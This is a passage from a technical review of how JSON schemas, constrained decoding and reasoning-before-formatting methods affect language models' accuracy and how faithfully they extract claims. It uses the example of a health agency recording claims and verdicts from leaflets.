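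Without constraints, about 24% of correct free-form answers became wrong in a structured format. This lowered accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points, but wrong answers that became right raised it by about 11. Some of these changes are ordinary sampling variation. Each model answered each question once at a temperature of 1, so two free-form runs would also have differed on many questions.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning lowers accuracy only when it leaves out necessary steps. On the four-letter puzzle, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 73 tokens in constrained JSON and scored 9.8%. When it reasoned in prose and then wrote a constrained JSON answer, it averaged 157 tokens and scored 65.2%. On school maths, Qwen3.5 4B also wrote far less in JSON (164 tokens compared with 281), but its accuracy was almost the same (90.6% compared with 91.8%).

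GPT-4o-mini wrote more tokens with Fan's long template than in free-form text and still lost 26 points, so length doesn't fully explain the loss. Many of those tokens restated the problem or listed possible mistakes, so the model may still have done less of the calculation. Fan classified 81 problems that a model solved in free-form text but not with the template. The most common error, in 30 cases, was leaving out reasoning, followed by arithmetic mistakes in 22 and a wrong approach in 21.

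The improvement from hidden reasoning also supports this explanation, since it gives a model room to work before it writes the first field.

### Does the decoder distort the answer?

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the decoder clearly isn't the main cause of the average loss, but the extra maths losses under enforced JSON are too large to dismiss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes the format tax to the decoder rather than the request.

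Part of the disagreement may come from where the constraint starts. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared nine open models with and without an enforced schema. Two of them normally write out their reasoning before the answer, so a constraint on the whole response also restricted that reasoning. The study therefore added a test that applied the schema only after the reasoning. Without such a test, harm from restricting the reasoning could be mistaken for harm from blocking.

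The serving software can also change the result. Ray got similar scores for the Qwen models from two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, but different scores for SmolLM2. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a survey in which one model's accuracy on school maths varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs, with the same prompts and hardware. A loss attributed to the decoder may therefore be partly due to the particular program used.

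### Does the model lack spare capacity?

According to Fan, a model close to the limit of its ability can't solve a problem and keep track of brackets, field names and quotation marks at the same time. This would explain why JSON barely affected school maths but made GPT-4o-mini worse at hard problems, even though that model never hit the token limit. It would also explain why the template harmed GPT-4o-mini more than a prose request for the same analysis did.

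Explaining the loss by limited capacity risks being circular, because any model that loses accuracy could be said to lack capacity. Fan partly avoids this by estimating each model's capacity from its free-form accuracy on other hard tasks. Models with lower estimates generally lost more accuracy in JSON. The rank correlation was 0.50 across 16 model-task pairs (p = 0.047), but this is modest evidence because the pairs came from only four models.

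Lee and colleagues' results fit the idea less well. In free-form text, OLMo 3 7B scored 90.5% on competition maths, GPT-5.4 nano 88.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 91.8%. If accuracy were a good measure of spare capacity, asking for JSON should have affected them about equally. Instead, OLMo lost 6.3 points, GPT-5.4 nano lost half a point and Haiku gained one.

Training for structured output could explain that difference. It would also explain why GPT-5.4 nano handles enforced JSON but performs far worse in XML, since a general lack of capacity should hurt performance in both formats. The companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

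Missing reasoning is the best-supported of the three explanations because it accounts for losses with and without constraints and for the failures of answer-only schemas. The decoder probably adds to the loss in some small open models. Capacity is more useful for predicting which models are vulnerable than for explaining what goes wrong. A model that recognises the copper-bracelet leaflet's claim as a myth needs little reasoning to judge it. The risk of a wrong judgment would be greater for a leaflet that requires a dose calculation.

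### Which models the evidence covers

The losses are best established in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 families, and in the older closed models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 nano. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3.5 family, up to 27 billion parameters. None of these experiments includes an open model above 32 billion parameters, so larger open models could behave more like the closed models.

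The newest closed models in these tests are GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Fan tested a Gemini model. Their experiments predate GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models in Potash's tests of probabilities. It is reasonable to expect a short schema to cause little loss in models like these, especially with hidden reasoning on, but this extrapolates from older models.

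## Does strict JSON make extracted fields less faithful to the source?

In the tests above, models lost accuracy to JSON mostly on problems that take several steps to solve. To fill in the claim field for the copper-bracelet leaflet, a model only has to find the sentence that makes the claim and copy it. In experiments on similar record-filling tasks, enforcing a schema usually made little difference to the content, and it helped some small models. But records that followed the schema still contained many errors, and a badly designed schema can cause more.

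### Why the losses on maths may not carry over

Lee and colleagues tested writing as well as the reasoning tasks described earlier, but they did not test extraction. If a format request lowers accuracy mainly by cutting out reasoning, a task that needs little reasoning should lose little accuracy. Constrained decoding should also have little effect inside the claim field, where nearly any text is valid.

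Results from medical records support the first prediction. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) had 15 open models turn about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports into structured records. They compared six kinds of prompt, including one with three worked examples and one with such examples plus step-by-step reasoning. Across 105 combinations of model and report set, the prompt with examples alone ranked first 28 times, while the one that added reasoning ranked first 10 times. A series of smaller, linked questions ranked first most often, 37 times.

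Writing out the reasoning therefore doesn't seem to matter much for most of these fields. But every answer ended up as JSON, so the study can't show whether the format itself made the answers worse. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek R1, also reason before answering regardless of the prompt.

Models had more trouble extracting how certain a statement was than what it was about. On English reports about soft-tissue tumours, the best configuration scored 0.92 for the tumour's location but 0.66 for whether a finding was suspected or confirmed. Human experts also agreed less on certainty (0.72) than on location (0.92). Spaanderman and colleagues scored categories and free text differently, so the scores for the two fields may not be strictly comparable. A leaflet that says bracelets "may" relieve stiffness presents the same difficulty in any output format.

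Some fields need calculation as well as copying. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, Han and Jalagam (2025) describe a contract that gave no end date but ran for 50 days from 2 February 2024. Their model calculated the end date in steps and got 24 March, which they present as correct. The right date is 23 March, because 2024 was a leap year. A claim field rarely needs arithmetic, but a model may have to piece together a claim spread over several sentences of the leaflet.

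When Lee and colleagues asked five models to compose text in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, writing quality fell by 4.8 to 15.7 percentage points. The drop was about as large when the judge, GPT-5.2, saw the text with the markup removed. This kind of loss could affect a field that holds a long summary, but there is little room for it in a claim field that holds a copied sentence.

### Restaurant orders with and without an enforced schema

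*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) compared a format request with an enforced schema on 300 restaurant orders. Each model had to return a record of the items, any allergies or dietary rules the customer mentioned, and a status (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety). Both conditions used the same prompt, which contained the schema, but in one the service also enforced it.

The task resembles filling in a claim-and-verdict record, because the model copies the items from the customer's words and judges the status itself. Li set the temperature to zero and counted an order as correct only if the status, every item and every restriction were exactly right. The table gives percentages of the 300 orders. "Wrongly accepted" means the model accepted an order it should have rejected or queried.

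| Model | Valid, requested | Valid, enforced | Correct, requested | Correct, enforced | Wrongly accepted, requested | Wrongly accepted, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 100.0 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 45.0 | 41.7 |

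The five-order difference for gpt-oss-120b could be chance (p = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 5.0 points lower to 1.7 points higher), and so could Llama's gain of 13 orders (p = 0.12). Llama's drop in wrongly accepted orders probably isn't chance (p = 0.001).

With greedy decoding, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 already wrote valid records every time, so blocking tokens can hardly explain their small losses. Ordinary variation between runs is a more likely cause.

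Llama's score changed more on some kinds of order than it did overall. With the schema enforced, it got 19 of the 30 orders with negations right, up from 6, but only 11 of the 30 simple orders, down from 16. It also dropped from 29 to 23 on orders that broke a customer's dietary rule. Li generated the orders from templates, so the 30 in each group are similar, and one change in the model's behaviour can affect the results on many of them. Still, enforcement may change accuracy on some kinds of claim even when the average stays the same. A health agency should therefore check accuracy on leaflets that say "does not cure" separately from those that say "cures".

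Valid records often had the wrong content. Qwen3 recorded two bowls with avocado for a customer who wanted "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado". It also accepted pineapple on a burger, although the menu didn't offer it. With gpt-oss-120b, the status was right for at least 98% of orders in both conditions, so nearly all its errors were in what it copied. The equivalent for the leaflet is a correct verdict beside an inaccurate claim. If a leaflet says that copper bracelets help "some patients" and the model omits those words, the schema can't catch the error, because both versions are valid text.

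### News articles, leases and receipts

*CienaLLM* (Vela-Tambo, Gracia and Dominguez-Castro, 2025) used open models to identify the effects of droughts reported in Spanish newspaper articles. For each article, the model filled in four yes-or-no fields, one each for farming, livestock, water and energy. Half of the 384 configurations asked for JSON directly, and the other half had the model answer in prose and then convert its answer to JSON in a second call.

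The direct request produced unreadable output 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the two calls. Two Llama models accounted for many of the failures, with average failure rates of 13% and 19% when asked directly. The F1 score combines the share of reported effects that were real with the share of real effects the model found. Among readable answers, it averaged 0.803 for the direct request and 0.808 for the two calls, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

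This is close to a direct measurement of how much format constraints hurt extraction, and the loss is half a point out of 100. However, the F1 scores exclude unreadable answers, which would have been missing data for anyone using the output. The fields also hold only yes or no, so they can't show whether a model preserves a claim's wording.

Models had more trouble with a harder schema, which required a list of the provinces affected by a drought. Half of the outputs from Qwen2.5 7B were unreadable, even with a second call for formatting. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B wrote readable lists 98% of the time but found only 34% of the affected provinces. Articles often imply a place by naming a river or reservoir, so many of these omissions may be failures of inference. There was no free-form comparison, so it is unknown how much the format contributed to the errors.

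Vela-Tambo and colleagues also built a version that collects the record through a tool call, but they didn't test it because their serving software didn't support tool use with the Gemma models. Han and Jalagam, who work at the document-storage company Box, compared extraction with and without a tool call on lease contracts with more than 40 fields. With the tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score rose from 0.39 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.40 to 0.42, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's stayed at 0.36. They don't report how many leases they used or how many answers without the tool had formatting errors, so part of Claude's gain may come from fewer such errors. All three models are now old.

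Very small models can gain a lot from constraints on simple tasks. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, average content accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 77.1% to 92.9% with one decoding library and 98.6% with another. Some such gains come from correct formatting rather than better reading of the source. Given a receipt, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the prices as text where the schema called for numbers, and scored zero on the task. Phi-4-mini had read the prices correctly, and because the benchmark has only 14 tasks, this one receipt is enough to explain its whole improvement from 92.9% to 100% with constrained decoding.

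In the same benchmark, the constrained Llama 3.2 1B had to send an email and filled the body with a useless "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It received full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

Larger benchmarks don't settle the question. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) covers six constrained-decoding systems and about 10,000 schemas from real applications, and output quality is one of its three measures. But according to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), *JSONSchemaBench* focuses on how many schemas a system can handle and how efficiently, rather than on whether the content is accurate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* also cites ExtractBench, a set of 35 PDF documents on which leading models had a field pass rate of only 4.6%. Those documents average about 370 fields each, so they are a poor guide to a record with two fields.

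None of these experiments measured whether a restated claim kept the the original's strength and hedges. Their results make it unlikely that JSON causes capable models to restate claims much less faithfully, but they could have missed a small tendency to drop "may" or "some".

### Fields that a model has to fill

A model may have to write something false when the schema has no place for the right answer. For the earlier leaflet about bus times, a model could write "No health claim" in the required claim field, because that field accepts any text. But it would also have to choose one of the three permitted verdicts, and each would falsely imply that it had judged a claim.

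Field order also affects faithfulness. If the claim field comes first, a model that has written "No health claim" there will probably choose "unclear" as the verdict. A model that has to give the verdict first may write "false" and then invent a claim to match.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, calls this tendency to fill an empty slot "completion pressure." Kumar's system has GPT-4o read each invoice twice. In the first reading, GPT-4o looks for the value of a named field, and Kumar expects it to produce an answer even when the invoice doesn't contain one. In the second, it lists whatever values stand out. If only the first reading finds a value, the system treats that value as suspect.

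The evidence for completion pressure is indirect. GPT-4o got 26.6% of the invoice fields wrong, but poor scans caused many of those errors, and Kumar didn't count invented values separately or test a schema that permits an empty answer. With the second reading added, the system ranked a correct field above an incorrect one 92.8% of the time, up from 91.1%. Ranking by the model's own token probabilities was right only 70.5% of the time, so the model could assign an invented claim about the same probability as a copied one.

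The usual remedy is to permit null and to explain when to use it. Lin quotes a description from OpenAI's own examples that ends with the words "Null otherwise". For the leaflet record, the two fields could look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": {
    "type": ["string", "null"],
    "description": "The leaflet's main health claim, whether or not it is true. Null if it makes none."
  },
  "verdict": {
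    "type": ["string", "null"],
    "enum": ["true", "false", "unclear", null],
    "description": "Whether the claim is true. Null if there is no claim."
  }
}
```

Here "unclear" means the leaflet makes a claim but the evidence doesn't settle it, and null means there is nothing to judge. A schema that used one value for both would give untested remedies and bus timetables the same label. Leaving out "unclear" would force the model to give a definite verdict on the untested supplement discussed earlier.

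Models don't always flag a problem when the schema lets them. In Li's experiment, the schema permitted "needs clarification", which was the correct status when a customer ordered something that wasn't on the menu. The four models still accepted an average of 58.3% of such orders when the prompt only requested the format, and 51.7% when the service enforced the schema. Gemma 2 2B accounts for part of this, but Qwen3 made the same kind of mistake. Enforcement didn't make the mistake more common, so the tendency to fill slots seems to come more from the models and the task than from the decoder.

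Allowing null could also lead a model to leave the field empty when it judges a claim false. The agency would then file a leaflet that promises a cure with those that make no health claim. Developers can measure both invented and missing claims by running leaflets with and without health claims through the same schema, then counting missing claims in the first group and invented claims in the second.

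A field's type can similarly create false precision. If a schema required the percentage of patients whom the bracelets help, but a leaflet contained only the phrase "most patients", the model would have no number to copy. It might write 75, which would pass every format check.

### Right values in the wrong record

If the agency sends 50 leaflets in one call and wants a single nested record back, the model also has to put each claim under the right leaflet. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that step separately in *Right Values, Wrong Places*. They gave six open models lists of 48 ready-made records, each with four values such as a city and a street, and asked the models to arrange them in a nested JSON hierarchy. The input stated where every record belonged, so a short program could have placed them all correctly.

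On a five-level hierarchy with 48 records, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. None of the three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters got more than one of 24 lists entirely right. With 16 records, they put nearly all the values they kept in the right place and got between 10 and 20 of the 24 lists entirely right. Two larger models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, put more than 99% of the values in the right place even with 48 records.

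Of the misplaced values that Zhang and colleagues could trace, 98.6% had moved together with the rest of their record. For the agency, the likely error is therefore that a claim and its verdict stay together but appear under the wrong leaflet. For example, "Copper bracelets cure arthritis" could appear under a leaflet about exercise, with the correct verdict "false" beside it. Checking the verdict against the claim would not reveal that the claim had been attributed to the wrong leaflet.

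Gemma often closed a bracket too early, which put later records outside the group they belonged to. A misplaced bracket can still give valid JSON, and these errors hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues enforced only valid JSON. Enforcing the exact shape of the hierarchy made Ministral 3 8B correct every time, but Gemma then tended to leave out a whole top-level group until the grammar also fixed the number of groups.

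Zhang and colleagues did just as well without constrained decoding by sorting the input into the order of the desired output and having the model write each record under its full path instead of inside nested brackets. With both changes, all three smaller models got every list right. The agency could more simply send one leaflet per call and have its own software file the result.

Because the records came ready-made, the experiment doesn't show how often models mix up claims they extract from running text. A model might also attach the verdict on one claim to another claim in the same leaflet, an error that moving whole records intact wouldn't produce.

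### Descriptions that contradict the prompt

A schema's descriptions can change the content even when its structure is sound. In Lin's experiment with swapped definitions, described earlier, the system prompt was always correct. These are the accuracies with no definitions in the schema and with the swapped ones:

| Model | Hidden reasoning | No definitions in schema | Swapped definitions in schema |
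|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | off | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 100.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 100.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 100.0% | 93.3% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so Haiku's 7.1% means it was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 scored 100% without those definitions and 27 points lower with them, while the older GPT-5.4 lost nothing. A newer or more accurate model is therefore not always less likely to follow wrong definitions. Hidden reasoning gave GPT-5.5 and Sonnet little or no protection.

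The opposite problem also occurred. GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% when the correct definitions were only in the system prompt but 77.1% when they were only in the schema, and GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. Some models thus give schema descriptions too little weight, while others let them override the prompt. Lin advises developers to use a single definition for both places, so that editing the prompt can't leave an old version in the schema.

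Real conflicts would usually be subtler than the one between Lin's definitions, which flatly contradicted each other. Suppose the agency's prompt asks for the leaflet's claim as written, but an old schema describes the claim field as "an accurate statement about the treatment". A model that follows the schema would write "Copper bracelets do not cure arthritis". If the same schema described the verdict as "whether the leaflet makes this claim", a model that copied the claim correctly could mark it "true". Both records would be valid JSON, and the errors would repeat across every leaflet the agency processed.

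## Does it help to reason first and format later, or to ask for the two fields separately?

When a format request lowers a model's accuracy, the usual remedy is to let the model reason in free form and impose the format afterwards. Researchers have done this with a second call, with hidden reasoning, and by turning on constraints partway through an answer. These methods recover much of the lost accuracy on maths and logic problems. But when the record contains a claim and a verdict, a model that reasons first may argue about whether the leaflet is right before it has written down what the leaflet says. The experiments on maths and logic couldn't detect this risk.

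### A second call, or hidden reasoning in one

In two-pass generation, the first call gives the model only the task, and the second asks it to rewrite its answer in the required format. With hidden reasoning, a single prompt includes both the task and the format, but the model works through the problem before it starts writing the formatted output.

Lee and colleagues compared both methods with a direct request, using the six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks and four formats from their main tests. Two passes significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 percentage points. Hidden reasoning raised it in 43 and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. The results differed by task, with 24 comparisons for each:

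| Task | Two passes, better | Hidden reasoning, better | Hidden reasoning, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Logic puzzles | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Hidden reasoning was therefore the better choice for maths, and two passes were safer for logic puzzles. Long hidden reasoning may have caused the eight losses by using up the 8,192-token limit.

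Two passes often scored higher than free-form text, even though the second call is only meant to convert the first call's answer. Qwen3 8B, for example, averaged seven points above its free-form score on the science questions. The second call must sometimes have supplied or changed an answer, perhaps where the first had ended without a clear choice. That is welcome in a maths test, but when the task is to extract claims from a leaflet, changing a claim misreports the source.

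Hidden reasoning didn't help with writing. In the LaTeX test described earlier, two passes cut the largest loss in quality from 15.7 points to 7.0. With hidden reasoning and a single pass, the largest loss was 18.6 points. SmolLM3 3B did worst with both methods combined, losing 12.9 points.

Asking for a format had little effect on the hidden reasoning. At most about 3% of its sentences mentioned formats, and its length depended mostly on the question. A verdict, unlike a format, is part of the task, so the model is likely to reason about it before writing either field.

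Two passes roughly double the number of tokens and make the user wait for two answers. The newer closed models lost little accuracy when they answered in JSON, so a second pass may not make them more accurate.

### Two phases in one answer

A developer can also ask for both steps in one prompt. Fan told models to solve a problem in prose first and then, after a separator, to put the solution into the long JSON template. These are the scores on hard competition maths:

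| Model | Free-form | Long template | Prose, then long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

The method recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o did better with it than in free form, probably because the two-phase prompt gave more guidance than the one-line free-form request.

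A shorter schema can work as well. The two-field version removed all or nearly all of the loss for both Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so a separate reasoning phase may add nothing when the record is short.

The extra phase matters more for tool calls. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when it could reason in one turn and submit the tool call in the next, compared with 10% when it had to call the tool immediately. With hidden reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7's score on AIME problems in JSON rose from 91.0% to 94.7%, but that is only five more problems out of 133, so it could be chance.

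### Turning on the constraints partway through

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in a single call, without a two-phase prompt. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token. From then until the record is complete, the decoding software blocks every token that would break the schema. The model still has its reasoning as input when it fills in the fields.

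The choice of trigger matters a great deal. An opening curly bracket seems natural because every JSON record starts with one, but models also write curly brackets in formulas. If the software treats such a bracket as the start of the record, it cuts off the reasoning. The alternative is to wait for the marker with which the model ends its text. The table shows scores on school maths without worked examples:

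| Model | JSON enforced throughout | Trigger: bracket or end of text | Trigger: end of text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.9% | 59.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.2% | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.6% | 65.8% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.7% | 61.9% | 93.4% |

When a bracket triggered the format constraint, every model here did worse than when it reasoned inside the JSON, and Qwen3.5 9B scored more than 31 points lower than when the constraint started after the reasoning ended. On the last-letters puzzle, where models have little reason to write brackets, the choice of trigger changed scores by less than two points. A leaflet about bracelets contains no formulas either, but a model that has seen the schema might draft a record while reasoning and trigger the constraint too early.

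Switching adds only 5 to 20 tokens per answer. In their later paper on constrained decoding, Nguyen and colleagues report that it added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call nearly doubled token use.

Switching also seemed more accurate than two passes at turning the same reasoning into a final answer, but most of its advantage came from constraining that answer, which a developer can do with either method. With no constraints on the second call, Qwen3 1.7B answered 9.1% of last-letters questions correctly only with switching and 0.4% correctly only with two passes. When Nguyen and colleagues enforced JSON and exactly four letters in the second call, the two-pass score rose from 60.7% to 68.9%, close to the 69.7% for switching.

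Both methods can introduce copying errors. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model's reasoning ended with "$52,500", but the record contained "52", perhaps because the schema didn't allow a comma. In another, the reasoning ended with 0, but the record contained 30. Second-pass models made different mistakes. When choosing among 49 diseases, they sometimes put an introductory sentence before the diagnosis, which made a correct answer hard to read. They also removed stray hyphens from last-letters answers, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

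### Alternating between free and constrained text

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that a grammar which permits only a final answer limits the problems a model can solve. Lee and colleagues describe the limit as TC⁰, a class of problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. Written reasoning relaxes this limit because the model can use each new token as input to a further step.

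The remedy is to add grammar rules that allow reasoning before the answer. A free-text reason field placed before the verdict does this in an ordinary JSON schema. CRANE goes further by letting the model alternate between free and constrained text, with a pair of delimiters marking where the constrained text begins and ends. It improved accuracy on symbolic maths and logic by up to 10 points over both ordinary constrained decoding and free generation.

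Nguyen and colleagues object that only the prompt makes the model put its final answer between the delimiters. They also report much higher scores for their own method on the same symbolic maths problems, such as 59% against CRANE's 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because they took CRANE's scores from the original paper but marked their own answers by hand, accepting different ways of dividing and rounding as equivalent.

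### Drafting and then constraining

Reddy and colleagues combine a free draft with an enforced schema. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. A model reads the prompt and writes a draft with no constraints.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, reads the prompt and the draft and writes the record under constrained decoding.

The draft should reduce the projection tax by making the required tokens more likely. In the earlier example, forcing an unlikely opening bracket added about 4.6 to the tax. If a finished draft raises the bracket's probability to 0.90, forcing it adds only about 0.1. The draft also helps with the fields, because the model can copy an answer it has already worked out.

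The table compares ordinary constrained decoding with the draft method. The competition problems also have a free-text score, from a plain prompt with no constraints. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model size | School maths, constrained | School maths, draft first | Competition maths, free text | Competition maths, constrained | Competition maths, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
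| 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Drafting helped every model but didn't recover the whole loss. On competition maths, it recovered about three quarters of the loss for the two smallest models, but only a third for the 7B model and two fifths for the 14B one. If those larger models' drafts were as accurate as their free-text answers, the second step must have made many correct answers wrong, or written them in a way the scoring rejected.

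Lee and colleagues attribute most of the original loss to the request, whereas Reddy and colleagues attribute it to the decoder. On competition maths, describing the JSON schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. If the schema had only an answer field, as in their worked example, these results show how much a model gains from reasoning before it answers, but not the effect of blocking tokens in itself.

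Writing the record takes less ability than drafting the answer. A 7B model that drafted and a 1.5B model that wrote the record scored about 91% on school maths, compared with 86% for a single 14B model under format constraints. A developer can also generate several drafts and keep the one that makes the tokens permitted by the format most likely. This favours drafts that are easy to convert into the record, but a draft that confidently reaches the wrong verdict may be just as easy to convert as a correct one.

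The only test of faithfulness was on short summaries, where a judge model preferred the draft method to ordinary constrained decoding in roughly 80% of comparisons. This is encouraging for text fields, but the preference rate doesn't measure how many summaries misreported something.

### How a draft can change the claim

Suppose a model drafts this about the copper leaflet: "The leaflet suggests that copper bracelets help people with arthritis. Two trials found no benefit, so this is false." The reasoning is sound, but the model has changed the leaflet's "cure" to "help". When the model fills in the claim field, it has both wordings as input, and the draft's is the more recent. If the developer sends only the draft to the second call, the leaflet's wording can't be recovered.

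The draft also contains an argument against the claim. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, most models became less faithful to documents they disbelieved when they reasoned first, even though the prompt asked only what the document claimed. Asking for a verdict as well gives the model more reason to dispute the source in its draft. Putting the claim field first doesn't prevent this, because the model writes the draft before either field.

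Each rewriting step adds errors. In a hypothetical example, if the draft states the claim faithfully for 95% of leaflets and the second step copies it faithfully 98% of the time, about 93% of the records will have a faithful claim. The second step can improve on the draft only if it is also given the leaflet.

A developer could reduce the risk by having the model quote the relevant sentence before drafting, then copy that quotation into the claim field. A simple program can then check that the quotation appears in the leaflet. This check would catch "help" in place of "cure", but it wouldn't detect that the model had quoted the wrong sentence or left out a qualification in the next one.

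### Extracting in one call and judging in another

Separate calls prevent the model from fitting the claim to a verdict it has written or expects to write. The first call contains the leaflet and a schema with only a claim field, and it doesn't mention a verdict. The second contains the extracted claim and a request to judge whether it is true. The developer can also let the model reason at length in the second call without affecting the claim.

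*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses this arrangement to check the factual accuracy of models' answers. Its extraction prompt tells the model to extract every checkable claim, add none, and split compound sentences. The schema has a field for the claim and another called "span", apparently for the passage that contains it, but none for a verdict. A second prompt handles verification.

That prompt could cause two problems with leaflets. First, it defines a claim as something that could be true or false, which may lead the model to assess whether the claims are true. Asking what the leaflet says the bracelets do would avoid this. Second, it has the model split sentences, which can remove conditions. "Copper bracelets cure arthritis if you wear them every night" might become one claim that the bracelets cure arthritis and another about wearing them at night.

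Asking for the claim and the verdict in separate calls can prevent only the distortion that comes from asking for both together. It doesn't remove a model's disbelief. Zahraei and colleagues found distorted claims and refusals even when the extraction prompt didn't ask for a verdict. A model with hidden reasoning may also judge the leaflet in the first call without being asked.

### Joint and separate prompts compared

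No published study seems to compare asking for the claim and the verdict in one prompt with asking for each in a separate call. The closest comparisons are from extraction tasks, and their results are mixed.

*RegExtract* (2026) tested how well models extract values and their provenance (where each value came from) from regulations on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. One method extracted both together with one prompt, and the other extracted them in sequence. The sequential method matched the regulations better (F1 of 0.94 compared with 0.88), but the joint method was better at getting their values right (0.71 compared with 0.67). They took almost the same time per document (28.1 and 27.5 seconds).

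*RegExtract* shows that splitting a task can improve one part of a record while making another worse, so a developer has to score the fields separately. Its provenance field resembles a claim field because both record what is in the source, but neither of the two fields is a judgement, so the study can't show whether a verdict would distort a claim.

*Joint Extraction Matters* (2025) supports asking for all the fields together. Models extracted two to six fields from images of receipts, either all at once or with one question per field. They got every field right on a larger share of receipts when asked for all the fields at once, and this advantage grew with the number of fields.

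Part of that pattern is arithmetic. If each separate answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, two fields are both right 90% of the time, but six are all right only 74% of the time. With only two fields, a claim and a verdict, the disadvantage of asking separately should be small. The joint prompt also helped most when the fields depended on each other, as when the prices on a receipt have to add up to the total. A verdict depends on the claim in a similar way, but it shouldn't affect which claim the model extracts.

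More elaborate systems don't necessarily extract data better. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) compared a direct prompt with a staged workflow and a multi-agent system on 90 papers about intercropping (growing crops together). Both complex approaches generally did worse than the direct prompt. But when the comparison covered only papers for which all three approaches had produced a record, Qwen3.6-35B did slightly better with the workflow and Qwen3.5-122B with the agents. Both systems were far more complicated than two separate calls for the claim and the verdict, so the result is a reason to test added stages, but only weak evidence against separating the two fields.

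### What the second call costs and loses

The cost of a second call depends mainly on whether it includes the leaflet again. Suppose a leaflet has 800 tokens, each call needs 200 tokens of instructions, and a claim has 15 tokens. The totals for one leaflet are:

| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and verdict together | 1 | 1,000 |
| One claim, judged without the leaflet | 2 | 1,215 |
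| One claim, judged with the leaflet | 2 | 2,015 |
| Five claims, judged one at a time without the leaflet | 6 | 2,075 |
| Five claims, judged one at a time with the leaflet | 6 | 6,075 |

Asking for the two fields separately hardly changes the amount of output, since the model writes the same claims and verdicts either way. But a health agency with 10,000 single-claim leaflets would need 10,000 more calls. It could process many leaflets at once, but it would still have to extract each claim before requesting the verdict.

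Leaving out the leaflet saves tokens but can make a claim impossible to judge. "Copper bracelets cure arthritis" makes sense by itself, but the second call lacks the context needed to identify "they" and "the condition" in "They cured the condition in most wearers." *RegExtract* had a similar problem when it prompted for one field at a time, since most fields needed more context.

The first call could rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, but that gives the model another chance to change the wording. A safer option is to copy the claim exactly and put the product, the condition and the patients in a separate context field.

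Including the leaflet in the second call gives the model the context it needs and lets it judge the original sentence even if the first call softened it. But the verdict may then not match the recorded claim. If the leaflet promises a cure, the first call records "Copper bracelets may ease stiffness", and the second call judges the promise, "false" is right about the leaflet but appears beside a claim the model never judged.
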